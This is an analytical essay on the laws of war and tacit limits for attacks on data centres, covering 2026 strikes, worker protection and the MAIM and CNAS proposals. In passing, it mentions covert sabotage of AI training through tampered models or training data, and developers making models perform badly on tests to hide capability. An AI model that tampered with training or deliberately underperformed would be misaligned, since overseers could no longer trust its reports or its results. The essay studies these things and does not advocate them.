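Power use may not reveal whether a data centre does military work, because that work can be a small share of what the building does. Data centres themselves are hard to hide, and the Lowy Institute notes that they depend on exposed cooling units, generators and turbines. The three data centres that Ukraine bombed in October 2026, which belonged to the Russian internet company Yandex, had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, or 38 each on average. A server with eight advanced AI chips draws roughly 10 kilowatts, so 100 of them would use one megawatt. That is less than 3% of the average site's capacity, and a hot afternoon could change the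 site's power use by more.

The side that owns the military work knows where it is, so it can tell whether an attack hit it, but not what the attacker believed. The law judges a commander on the information he reasonably had, so a strike on a purely civilian data centre may be an honest mistake. An unharmed military site is just as ambiguous, because the attacker may never have discovered what it was. The attacker may not know what it has hit even afterwards, whereas the bomber crews over London and the Ruhr in 1940 at least knew what they had been trying to hit.

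### Government and commercial sites as a limit

Two enemies could avoid some of these difficulties by using ownership as the limit and sparing every commercial data centre, whoever rents space in it. Ownership is fairly easy to look up and changes slowly. Russia and Ukraine, both parties to Additional Protocol I, showed in the autumn of 2026 that they were far from such a limit.

*Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that Russian strikes in September damaged at least six Ukrainian data centres, most of them apparently commercial. One attack cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv. Russia's defence ministry justified strikes on two telecommunications companies' buildings by saying they supplied internet to Ukrainian forces (Xinhua, *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers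 serving Ukrainian military*, 2026). Two days later, the ministry said another Kyiv data centre had provided government and commercial services, including some for the army (Sputnik, *俄国防部：俄军在基辅市击中两数据处理中心*, 2026). Russia was thus openly saying that it had hit a building shared with civilian users, and that the army's partial use of it was enough to justify the strike.

Ukraine hit the three Yandex sites between 7 and 11 October. One housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI, and another housed the third. Yandex's cloud business had about 64,000 customers, and the attacks disrupted payments, taxis, food deliveries and smart speakers. President Zelensky explained, "We always respond in kind," and said Russia had attacked Ukraine's data centres.

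His explanation relied on the sites being data centres, regardless of what Yandex's computers were doing. The message to Moscow was much clearer than Iran's claim to be answering the attack on Darkhovin. But the legal argument was weak, because Article 52 also forbids reprisals against civilian objects. To qualify as military objectives, the Yandex sites would themselves have to contribute to Russia's war. They may have done so, but an appeal to retaliation cannot establish that.

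CEOBS's *The environmental risks from attacks on data centres* (2026) cites a conservative estimate of 27 attacks on data centres by 17 October. Given that record, an attacker that now spared commercial sites would noticeably change its behaviour, which might help the enemy recognise the limit. Persuading either side to want the limit is harder.

Ukraine runs its Delta battlefield management system on a commercial cloud, according to RUSI. A rule that protected all commercial data centres would protect Delta, while a Russian system on a military base would remain a target. Schelling thought enemies sometimes have to accept a limit that favours one side because they can find no other, but the later experiments with unequal payoffs give little reason to expect them to do so. Governments are also making ownership a weaker guide to how a data centre is used. Abuwasel points out that many require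 sensitive public data to stay inside their borders, which pushes official and commercial work into the same local buildings. A rule based on ownership could treat Batelco as either governmental or commercial, because it is a state company and Amazon is its reported tenant.

SMEX argues that data centres should not be lawful targets at all, which would remove the need to classify buildings. "No data centres" is as simple a rule as "no gas", but it conflicts with Article 52(2), and an army would have to spare computers that were helping the enemy find its soldiers. Armed forces would also have a strong reason to move more of their work into the protected buildings.

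### Separate military buildings

The most direct remedy is to keep military computing in separate buildings. Customary law requires governments to take feasible precautions to protect their civilians from the effects of attacks. Moffet and Travers read this as a duty to physically separate military from civilian data centres, and compare a shared one to a munitions factory in a residential area. UNIDIR treats strict separation as an open question, and Just Security makes it depend on what is practicable. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) stresses that where governments put data centres in peacetime may determine the risk to civilians.

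Some military data centres are already separate from civilian ones. South Korea built a dedicated data centre for its defence ministry, and when North Korean hackers broke into it, civilian data and services were unaffected. Amazon makes the Pentagon self-contained modular data centres that can work in remote places. A government that cannot separate everything could at least keep military work out of data centres that serve hospitals and banks.

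Separate rooms would not help much against a missile, because fire spreads and the rooms usually share power and cooling. Separate buildings cost far more. Suppose an army needs 10 megawatts of computing on an ordinary day and 60 in a crisis. It can rent the extra 50 from a commercial cloud when it needs them, but for its own building it has to buy them in advance. An AI data centre with its chips costs roughly $30 million a megawatt, so the army would spend $1.5 billion on equipment that sits idle most of the time. An army that uses its own data centre may also fall behind technically. Israel argues that large technology companies give it capabilities that state-owned data centres could not.

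Separation also has a military disadvantage, since it lets the enemy identify which building to bomb. An army that hides among civilian customers is harder to find, and an attacker that takes the presumption of civilian status seriously will hold back more often, so the army has an incentive to mix. A government could also abuse separation by building a conspicuous military data centre as a decoy while running the important work in a commercial one. An enemy that discovered this would have little reason to trust the distinction anywhere else.

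### Lists of civilian sites

A government could instead publish a list of data centres that do no military work, much as India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear installations. No government appears to have done so. James Shires of the think tank Virtual Routes told Desmarais that an agreement outlawing such attacks was unlikely to work against opponents willing to hit critical infrastructure.

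A list of civilian data centres would cost almost nothing to print, but it would reveal military sites by leaving them out. If 50 of Amazon's 900 data centres did military work, an accurate list of the other 850 would let an enemy identify those 50.

A dishonest government would include data centres its military uses on its list of civilian ones. If it would publish the same list as an honest government, the enemy learns nothing from it. Inspections would help somewhat. Suppose inspectors catch 60% of false declarations. Passing inspection would then multiply the odds that a list is honest by 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, raising an enemy's confidence from 50% to 71%. But inspectors would need records of which customers use which servers, and companies and their clients would resist sharing them. The findings could also go out of date quickly, because an army can rent servers the day after the inspectors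 leave, whereas a nuclear reactor on India's list will still be a reactor next January.

A cloud company might make a longer-lasting promise by using its contracts to bar military customers from named buildings and letting outside auditors check continuously. Hospitals and banks might pay extra for space there. The company would lose military business at those sites, and its own government could still override the ban in a war.

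### The digital emblem

The ICRC has been studying a narrower kind of marking since 2020. Its digital emblem would be an electronic counterpart of the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, which identify protected medical services and Red Cross operations in war. A hospital's servers, for example, would carry a mark that other computers can read.

Researchers at ETH Zurich have designed one version of the mark. A recognised authority signs it cryptographically so that outsiders cannot forge it, and software can check it without revealing the check. Military hackers would not use a system that alerted the target to their presence.

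At their international conference in October 2024, governments and Red Cross organisations encouraged the ICRC to continue its work on a digital emblem. The following year the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet, set up a working group on digital emblems. A finished standard would not create a legal duty by itself. Governments would have to add the emblem to the treaties or agree separately to honour it.

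The emblem would cover medical and humanitarian systems but not banks, shops or AI developers, so it would not mark a whole commercial data centre as civilian. It is intended for hackers rather than drone crews, but it could still affect a decision to bomb, because a planner who scanned the network and found a hospital's emblem could no longer say that harm to patients was unforeseeable.

The software for digital emblems should be cheap, but somebody has to issue the emblems, withdraw them when systems change and persuade enemies to trust the issuer. The emblems could also lead criminals to hospitals, which already suffer ransomware attacks. An army could also put the emblem on its own servers. Existing law forbids misuse of the red cross, but a false emblem on a server could go undetected for years, unlike a false cross on a truck, which is exposed as soon as someone sees soldiers climbing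 out.

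## Equipment versus people as a limit on attack

Ownership, contracts and emblems all distinguish one building from another. An attacker could instead distinguish the machines in a building from the people who work there, and promise to attack only the machines. Trump's decision to call off air strikes on Iran in 2019 and Kreps and Das's findings on deaths in cyber attacks suggest that leaders and the public already make this distinction.

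Iran's Revolutionary Guards (IRGC) appeared to offer a limit of this kind on 31 March 2026, a month after their first strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. The IRGC threatened companies' buildings and told employees to leave.

### A building for each assassination

The IRGC named 18 companies and accused them of helping the United States and Israel to find and kill Iranians. The full list, in bne IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* (2026), is mostly American technology firms, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, along with JP Morgan, Boeing and two companies from the UAE. The IRGC threatened to destroy one of their facilities for every assassination in Iran, starting at 8 pm Tehran time on 1 April. According to Quartz, the killings it complained of included those of Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and the IRGC's commander,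 Mohammad Pakpour.

Iran was offering to answer deaths by damaging property, which is milder than killing in return. It could have done worse, since its missiles can reach an occupied office tower in Dubai. If Iran spared office workers in the Gulf, that would therefore be stronger evidence of its aims than its failure to hit the United States, which was out of range.

The offer was badly defined as a bargain, though. Business Recorder's *Iran Guards say will target US tech firms if more leaders killed* (2026) translates the penalty as destroying the companies' "relevant units", while in Quartz's version Iran would destroy a whole company for each assassination. The two sides would also have counted assassinations differently. Iran used the word for the killing of Pakpour, but an American officer could call that an ordinary attack on an enemy commander. If a raid killed five generals, Iran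 might destroy one building or five in response. Such an exchange rate is a matter of degree, so enemies would have to agree on what to count before they could agree on whether anyone had exceeded it.

The penalty would also have fallen on the companies and their Gulf hosts, who stood to lose the buildings, rather than on the governments that decided whom to kill. Iran may have hoped that the companies and hosts would lobby Washington.

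Iran also did not keep to its own list. Amazon was not among the 18 companies, although an Iranian list from earlier in March had included it. Yet the IRGC presented its strike on Batelco's headquarters the next day as an attack on Amazon. Anyone working with Amazon's servers there who had checked the new list would have been falsely reassured.

### Warnings that save lives and spread fear

The law of war requires an attacker to give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. It also forbids threats whose main purpose is to terrorise civilians. The IRGC's statement had features of both a warning and such a threat. It gave a starting time and told people living within a kilometre of the companies to leave. But Aaj News' *Iran to target US tech firms if more leaders killed* notes that it gave no locations for the attacks, and it addressed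 residents "in all countries of the region". If that includes Israel, it covers a great many people. Intel alone employs 9,355 there, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran issues direct strike threat to Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Google*.

Residents had even less information to act on than employees. A circle with a radius of one kilometre covers 3.14 square kilometres, so circles around all 29 sites on Iran's earlier list would cover about 91 square kilometres if none overlapped. At 5,000 people per square kilometre, a plausible density for a city, about 455,000 people would have to leave home before an attack on perhaps one building, with no date for their return.

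An attacker that wants to save lives still has a reason to give vague warnings, because the enemy can use a precise address to decide where to put its air defences. But vague warnings are also an easy way to disrupt an economy. On 11 March Iran told people throughout the region to stay a kilometre away from banks. Middle East Eye's *Iran says will hit economic targets in the region* (2026) reports that Citi then asked its Dubai employees to evacuate their offices and that HSBC closed all its branches in Qatar. A few days later the IRGC told employees of American companies to leave sites it would "soon" attack, without making clear which companies it meant, according to L'Orient Today's *Iran Guards threaten to target US companies in region, urge evacuations* (2026).

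Some warnings came true. On 27 March the IRGC warned industrial firms to evacuate (Libnanews, *Iran’s IRGC tells US and Israeli industrial companies to evacuate*, 2026), and two days later it claimed to have struck factories in the UAE and Bahrain (Tasnim News Agency, 2026). When a warning comes true, people are more likely to heed the next one, which then saves more lives but also spreads more fear. Quartz reports that by 31 March some American companies had already asked their Gulf staff to work remotely.

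The warning of 31 March probably both protected people and frightened investors. It is weak evidence of restraint, because an IRGC that cared only about frightening investors could have issued the same text. A warning that named one building and gave an end time for the danger would be stronger evidence, since the attacker would give up surprise and some of the fear to save lives.

Völkerrechtsblog's *Who Are Legitimate Targets in Modern Armed Conflicts?* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that the threat spared individuals. The IRGC accused the companies of taking part in terrorism, and it is hard to see how that accusation could exclude the employees who did the work.

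### The dead at Bank Sepah

Iran had itself recently been a target when a missile hit Bank Sepah's building in Tehran on 11 March. One account says the missile struck a data centre. The foreign minister, Araghchi, said it struck a branch full of employees who were "laboring to ensure Iranians have food on the table" before the New Year (Shafaq News, *Tehran vows revenge for Israeli strike on national bank*, 2026).

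Iranian media reported deaths at the bank. Middle East Eye cites the semi-official Mehr agency, which reported an unspecified number of dead employees, and American Banker's *Iran names US banks as targets, ratcheting up cyber threat* (2026) cites state television, which said "several". HRANA (2026), a human rights news agency, independently recorded at least 14 civilians killed across Iran that day and 17 more dead whom it could not classify as civilian or military, but this national count doesn't show how many died at the bank. IranWire places the strike in the early hours, so "full" may be an exaggeration, although the bank was reportedly processing salaries at the time and may have had a night shift.

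An attacker can adopt a limit on intent ("we will not aim at staff") or a limit on outcome ("no staff will die"). Whoever bombed Bank Sepah may have aimed only at the computers and chosen the hour to spare people. If so, the attack kept within the first limit but broke the second. The victim can see who died, but only the attacker knows what it was aiming at.

Even a careful attacker cannot reliably keep to a limit of zero deaths. Suppose a data centre has 40 people inside by day and 8 at night, and a strike kills each person present with an independent probability of 0.3. A daytime strike would kill 12 people on average and a night strike 2.4. If a warning persuades six of the night shift to leave, the average falls to 0.6, which is 95% fewer deaths than by day. But the chance that at least one of the remaining two dies is still 1 − 0.7², or 51%, so the attacker would break the limit in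 about half of such strikes. If it promised "few deaths" instead, the enemy would have to guess how many deaths would break the promise.

The hour of an attack is also weak evidence of intent, because darkness also helps an attacker avoid air defences. The people who work at night are often guards. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian harm, lists an alleged Israeli or American strike on a Tehran warehouse at about 9:10 pm on 29 March that reportedly buried four guards.

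Iran's response to the attack on Bank Sepah suggests that it still gave some weight to the distinction between equipment and people. Araghchi promised retribution for what he called a crime against employees, but the military threatened banks and economic centres and told people to keep away from the banks, without openly threatening to kill bankers.

### When an engineer loses protection

After the strikes of March 2026, UNIDIR asked whether data-centre workers could themselves be lawful targets, but left the question open. The law of war protects civilians from direct attack "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". No treaty defines that phrase. The ICRC's 2009 interpretation, *Direct Participation in Hostilities*, is influential but not binding. It sets three criteria, all of which an act must meet to count as direct participation. The table applies them to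 a technician who keeps a shared server hall running and to an engineer who tunes an AI model for an army.

| Criterion | Technician | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects | Doubtful, since the work keeps computers running for every customer | Probably met if the model helps to find targets |
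| Direct causation: the act causes the harm in one step, or is an integral part of a specific operation that does | Not met by routine maintenance | Depends on whether the tuning serves a specific operation |
| Belligerent nexus: the design of the act is to support one side by harming the other | Not met by routine maintenance | Probably met, unless the engineer has no idea what the model is for |

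The technician resembles the civilian in an ICRC example who drives ammunition from a factory to a port. The enemy may attack the truck, but the driver remains a protected civilian, and the attacker must weigh the driver's probable death against the military advantage. In the same way, the server hall may be a military objective while the technician is not. A driver who takes ammunition to guns in action, however, participates directly in hostilities. By analogy, a technician might lose protection while knowingly restoring servers that an army needs for a strike already under way.

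Whether an engineer is participating directly in hostilities depends mostly on causation. Teaching a model to recognise vehicles in general resembles designing a weapon, which the ICRC treats as indirect participation even if the army could not fight without that weapon. Adjusting the model overnight to find the launchers that aircraft will bomb in the morning is closer to identifying targets, which the ICRC treats as direct participation.

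Many jobs fall between these two. Palantir, whose Maven system helps the American military find targets, has traditionally sent civilian engineers to work closely with its clients. Völkerrechtsblog argues that an engineer who helps operate Maven in the campaign against Iran may be participating directly in hostilities even without knowing which strikes will follow, but that most of the company's staff are not. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that an aggressive adversary may treat anyone who refines such a model as a direct participant. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* asks whether the engineer would then remain a target for as long as the army used the model. The ICRC ties the loss of protection to specific acts, so on its reading the answer should be no.

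The criterion of causation is disputed. Michael Schmitt, a law professor who took part in the ICRC's expert meetings, prefers to ask how critical a person's work is to the use of force. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025), he concedes that the answer lies on "a rather vague continuum". Völkerrechtsblog objects that a government could use such a test to justify killing almost any specialist it feared. The ICRC's "one causal step" test is less a matter of degree, but an enemy would struggle to apply it from outside because it can't see whether a particular engineer is improving a model in general or preparing a specific raid.

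None of this helps a state that attacks a rival's AI project in peacetime, because an engineer can directly participate in hostilities only during an armed conflict.

### Whether the line would hold

A limit of "machines but not people" is easier to recognise than the legal rule because an attacker does not have to sort engineers by task. It is also morally familiar. Schelling saw a similar distinction between sending an ally material and sending it people. Deaths are also easier to verify than military use of a server, because an employer can account for its staff within hours of a strike but may never learn what its customers were running.

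The distinction between equipment and people is also easier to apply to data centres than to most targets. A munitions factory needs its workers on site, but a few dozen people can look after a large server hall, and operators can do much of the work remotely. Building data centres far from cities would protect city residents, but staff on site would still be at risk.

An attacker that thinks expertise matters more than hardware has less reason to attack only equipment. Israel evidently thought so in June 2025, when it bombed Iran's nuclear sites and also killed scientists, at least 14 according to Georgia Tech. Its military said it had chosen them for their part in developing nuclear weapons. Schmitt is inclined to think the killings were lawful, while the ICRC's reading of the law would protect most such scientists.

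Even the ICRC's guidance records that some experts doubted whether protection should extend to a scientist whose knowledge might decide a war. A government that expected advanced AI to decide a war could raise the same doubt about a rival's leading researchers. Killing a few of them might achieve less than it hoped, because large AI developers employ many people who share code and methods, and the others would still have that knowledge. Destroying scarce chips could delay the rival longer. The temptation to kill researchers would be greatest early in a project, when only a handful of people understood it.

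UNIDIR expects that technology companies may also have to send civilian staff to the battlefield to maintain their systems. The enemy could then hardly destroy the equipment without endangering the people who maintain it.

For these reasons, deaths are likely to work better as a threshold than as a limit. An attacker cannot reliably promise that nobody will die, but both sides would probably notice a change when the first engineers died. The change would probably be larger if the attacker had sought them out at home, because an attack on a house far from any server leaves little doubt that the attacker meant to kill them.

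A firm promise to spare people would also give the defender a reason to keep them in the building. If the attacker would never strike an occupied data centre, eight night-shift workers could protect chips worth billions of dollars. The ICRC considers that civilians who stay beside a military target to deter an air attack generally keep their protection, although its experts could not agree on when such people lose it.

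## Proposals for limits on attacks against AI projects

Iran, Russia and Ukraine attacked data centres during wars that had begun for other reasons. Some writers on AI expect governments to attack data centres to stop a rival from building a particular AI system. The target might be in a nuclear-armed country that had until then been at peace with the attacker. The attacker would then badly need its victim to recognise that the attack had limits.

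### The ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*

The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (founder of the data company Scale AI). Superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it alone might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, so the three expect those rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which either superpower could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own.

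Under MAIM, a state acts first, once it sees a rival's project as an imminent threat, rather than retaliating after an attack as it would under mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They want MAIM to hold off the most dangerous projects for some years, until governments can verify what their rivals are doing.

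*Superintelligence Strategy* describes five levels of attack:

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers quietly degrade a training run.
3. Open cyber attacks, for example on a data centre's cooling system or a nearby power plant.
4. Physical attacks on data centres, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think are probably unnecessary.
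5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

*Superintelligence Strategy* advises governments to explain its escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistakes minor sabotage for the start of an invasion. By Schelling's standard, the best stopping places are near the top. Many people already see a difference in kind between a cyber attack and a physical one, and between hitting data centres and hitting everything else. The lower rungs are harder to tell apart, because a spy and a saboteur need much the same access and covert sabotage works best if nobody notices it. The third rung, overt cyber attacks, also mixes different targets. A power plant that supplies a data centre may supply a town as well, so hackers who shut it down could harm more civilians than a missile aimed at the servers.

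The proposal contains limits for the attacker, red lines for the developer, and one precaution that is neither.

| Part of the proposal | What kind of line it is |
|---|---|
| The five levels of attack | Possible limits on the attacker, but only if it promises to stop at one of them |
| Sparing data centres that merely run consumer services | Limit on the attacker |
| AI research that no longer involves people | Red line for the developer |
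| Heavy protection of an AI project against sabotage | Closer to a red line for the developer, since rivals may see it as a drastic escalation |
| Building data centres far from cities | A precaution by the developer, which makes it easier for the attacker to avoid killing civilians |

An escalation ladder also differs from a limit in what it leads the developer to expect. Hendrycks and Khoja want a state to use escalating sabotage to show growing discomfort and a willingness to go further. This puts pressure on the developer only if it expects worse to follow, whereas a limit can't reassure it unless it believes the attacker will stop. An attacker can both pressure and reassure the developer by making its next step conditional, for example by promising to stop at cyber attacks unless the developer restarts a particular training run. But the developer then has to know exactly what it must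 not do, so if the red line is unclear, the limit is too.

### Data centres far from cities

During the Cold War the superpowers put many of their missile silos far from large cities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend the same for large AI data centres, to keep cities out of the crossfire.

The advice to build data centres far from cities suits training better than everyday use. A training run can take place wherever there is enough electricity, and the Modern War Institute expects a single run to need up to a gigawatt, enough to power a city. The computers that answer users' questions respond faster when they are near the users. If developers followed the advice, the remote sites would mostly be training sites, and an attacker could spare every data centre near a city while still hitting the projects it feared. Both sides could check a site's distance from a city on a map, although they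 would have to agree how far is far enough. Some developers have built in cities instead. xAI, for example, built one of the world's largest training sites in Memphis, Tennessee, a city of about 600,000 people.

Data centres far from cities can be close to nuclear missiles, though. Cheyenne, Wyoming, a small city with large data centres, is next to an air force base that controls about 150 nuclear missiles. China has encouraged companies to build data centres in its thinly populated north and west, and has dug silos for hundreds of missiles in the same broad region. If missiles were flying towards a desert that contained both, a commander would have minutes to guess which was the target. Pakistan faced a similar problem in 2025, when India struck an air base near the offices of Pakistan's nuclear planners. If the country under attack has nuclear weapons, a data centre's distance from missile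 bases may matter more than its distance from cities.

Building data centres away from people should reduce deaths in any single attack, but it might make an attack more likely because it removes one reason not to attack. A government that would never fire on a site in Memphis might consider firing on an identical one in the desert.

### The CNAS report and Stokes's remarks

A year and a half after *Superintelligence Strategy*, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). The paper considers how the United States might stop China from being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. Jacob Stokes, who wrote the paper and worked on national security in the Obama administration, asks what would follow if AGI were imminent or already existed, without predicting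 either.

Much of his report is cautious. It argues that building AGI would not automatically let either country dominate the other, because the country that built it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons or influence, which might prove unworkable. This weakens the case for a hasty attack, since a government that expects its rival to need years to exploit a breakthrough has time to respond in other ways. The report makes nine main recommendations, none of which mentions bombing. They include holding a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to stop China from developing AGI, and setting up diplomatic channels on AI with China.

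The *South China Morning Post* broke the story that made the report famous, after Stokes spoke at an online event on 3 September. The Star ran it under the same headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). According to the *Post*, Stokes wrote that if China were close to AGI, the United States should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the system, perhaps before China had finished it. He added that officials would have to weigh the risk of a general war. *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, a French news article, quotes the report's description of strikes as the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

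At the event, Stokes said that the Department of Defense, the National Security Agency and others should begin to assess what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes him as writing that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in US–China relations. Wilkins joins this sentence to one that the *Post* reported as a spoken remark, so the quotation may come from either the report or the event. Stokes evidently thinks that China would treat bombing as different in kind from a cyber attack. He also wrote that cyber attacks to sabotage AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation.

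Chinese commentators responded to the idea of bombing, not to the recommended exercise. The news site Guancha called the data centres civilian infrastructure and said the proposal would push technological competition towards open war. Hu Xijin, a former editor of the state-run *Global Times*, threatened that China would retaliate beyond Asia and the Pacific by firing missiles at the American mainland, according to *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」！中共戰狼嗆：飛彈打美國本土* by the Taiwanese broadcaster 三立新聞網. Hu does not speak for the government, but his threat follows a simple rule that both countries would understand, that an attack on one homeland brings an attack on the other. He did not suggest that China would spare the American mainland if the United States hit only one building.

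An exercise could test how China would interpret an attack meant to be limited. A separate team would have to play China's leaders, and the organisers would have to tell that team only what Beijing would know in the first hours. If the participants all sat in one room and knew that the attack was supposed to be limited, they would learn when the United States might attack but not how China would interpret the attack.

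### Observing a rival's progress

A state that threatens sabotage has to know when its rival has gone too far. Large training sites are easy to find, but satellite photographs don't show what the model inside has learned. Several critics of MAIM think this will lead to mistakes. In Hendrycks and Khoja's summary, Jason Ross Arnold warns that rivals will observe AI progress poorly and that a sudden advance could surprise them, while Iskander Rehman, of the research organisation RAND, and his colleagues warn that a state with poor intelligence may attack too early. Sarah Kreps, in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that the ambiguous period before AGI increases the risk of miscalculation. Stokes's report also accepts that the arrival of AGI might not be a distinct or observable event.

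Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but blame the race to build superintelligence rather than MAIM. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI developers and prepare ways to disrupt them, and rivals who can see little may become more aggressive. They recommend verifying where AI chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. They think governments will accept such scrutiny only if the threat of sabotage gives them a reason to.

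This is a reasonable answer to anyone who assumes rivals would otherwise leave each other alone. It is less convincing about mistakes, because a government with prepared cyber weapons and a public promise to use them can act on a false alarm that would only worry a less prepared government. Until inspections begin, the threat also gives developers a reason to hide their progress, which makes false alarms more likely.

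### Red lines that nobody sees crossed

The main red line in *Superintelligence Strategy* is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and Khoja distinguish this from present practice, in which AI assists human researchers. A developer can approach this line gradually, as its staff review fewer of the AI's decisions, even though "no people involved" sounds like a difference in kind, much like "no gas" in war. The developer can also stay technically on the right side of the line by having one engineer approve everything. An outsider would not notice a developer approaching the line or crossing it.

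Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, argues that superintelligence has no distinct threshold either, and that the gap between states' capabilities matters more. A red line based on that gap would be especially hard to respect, because a developer could cross it without changing what it was doing if its rival's research stalled.

Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks that an intelligence recursion might take only days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that if there were less time, states could choose an earlier red line. An earlier line gives rivals more time but weakens the case for attack, because more of the projects that cross it will turn out to be harmless.

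Hendrycks and Khoja's most general reply is that deterrence does not need precise red lines. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyber attack on vital infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems eager to find out where that threshold lies. Laws often use words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a red line as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but they expect governments to clarify their positions through continuing talks. If talks fail, they say, the developer will learn from early sabotage that it has crossed a line.

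Both analogies are incomplete. Courts eventually settle arguments about what is reasonable, but rival states have no such court. A cyber attack that destroyed a power grid would be obvious, even if nobody knew beforehand exactly how much damage would bring retaliation, whereas a recursion could begin without anyone outside the company noticing. Vagueness may still help to deter a developer, which might be more cautious if it doesn't know exactly where the limit is. It helps much less after an attack, because a victim that doesn't know what it did wrong also doesn't know what would make the attacks stop.

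For sabotage to send the message that Hendrycks and Khoja want, the developer must recognise it as sabotage and know who did it. They argue that MAIM works even if the attacker is unknown, because the risk of losing a project still deters developers. Deterrence may work this way, but developers cannot attribute restraint to an attacker they cannot identify.

### A ceiling on training compute

A numerical threshold might make the red line more definite. The usual candidate is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report runs above 10²⁶, though President Trump later revoked the order. These rules only trigger legal duties, but a government could announce that it would sabotage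 any run above such a threshold.

Powers of ten stand out from other numbers, as an even split did in Schelling's bargaining experiments, but several of them could serve as the limit. The European and American figures are equally round, but one is ten times the other. A developer that wanted to go beyond 10²⁵ could propose 10²⁶ as the new limit, and later 10²⁷.

Outsiders also cannot count the operations. They can estimate them from the number of chips, each chip's speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and how long it lasts. Imagine that a rival correctly estimates that a site holds 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. One developer uses half of them for 60 days (5.2 million seconds) at 30% of full speed:

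50,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 5.2 million ≈ 0.8 × 10²⁶

Another uses all of them for 120 days at 50% of full speed:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 10.4 million ≈ 5.2 × 10²⁶

The first developer stays within a ceiling of 10²⁶ and the second exceeds it fivefold, even though their sites have the same buildings and chips. Power supply records would narrow the range, but a developer might be running several smaller jobs or serving customers on the same chips. It could also divide a large run among several sites.

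The ceiling would also restrict developers less each year. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, after two years a developer could achieve with the permitted compute what had once required eight times as much. Its rivals would then want to lower the ceiling, and any lower figure would be open to dispute.

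A government could instead base its red line on what a model can do. Stokes's report recommends tracking both the inputs to AGI and important performance thresholds. Test scores reflect what rivals fear more closely than inputs do, but the developer controls the tests. If a high score could provoke an attack, a developer would have good reason to keep the score secret or make the model perform badly.

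Nuclear testing provides a useful comparison. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, recalls that in early 1963 the American and Soviet positions on banning all nuclear tests differed only in the number of on-site inspections. The United States wanted seven a year and the Soviet Union would accept only about three. They never agreed on a number, but that summer they agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, leaving underground tests alone. This ban drew the line by where tests took place, a difference in kind rather than number, and it needed no inspections on Soviet soil.

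In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Because nobody could predict an explosion's force exactly, they agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations. Each side estimated the force of the other's tests from seismic waves, and in the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of probable violations. Many seismologists thought the American estimates had been too high, because the rock beneath the main Soviet test site carried the waves better than the rock in Nevada. The treaty entered into force only in 1990, after the two sides had negotiated better ways to measure. Even so, both seem to have stayed roughly within the limit. A compute ceiling might work similarly, but it would need negotiated definitions, measurements and allowances for error, which enemies relying on tacit bargaining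 would lack.

### One training site on a great power's soil

MAIM is meant to prevent attacks through deterrence. Rehman and his colleagues doubt that it would, because a developer would lose its project whether it gave in to the threat or was attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still force the developer to spend money on protection and might steer it towards less dangerous methods. But if Rehman and his colleagues are right, a state that has threatened an attack may have to either carry it out or back down.

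Rehman's group also calls the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a bid for total dominance is itself coercive and that stopping it can be proportionate self-defence. They also argue that norms will change once governments understand the stakes, pointing out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But a new norm would make an attack look limited only if the victim shared it. If Chinese leaders regarded a project as ordinary research, Washington's view that bombing it was proportionate would do little to reassure them.

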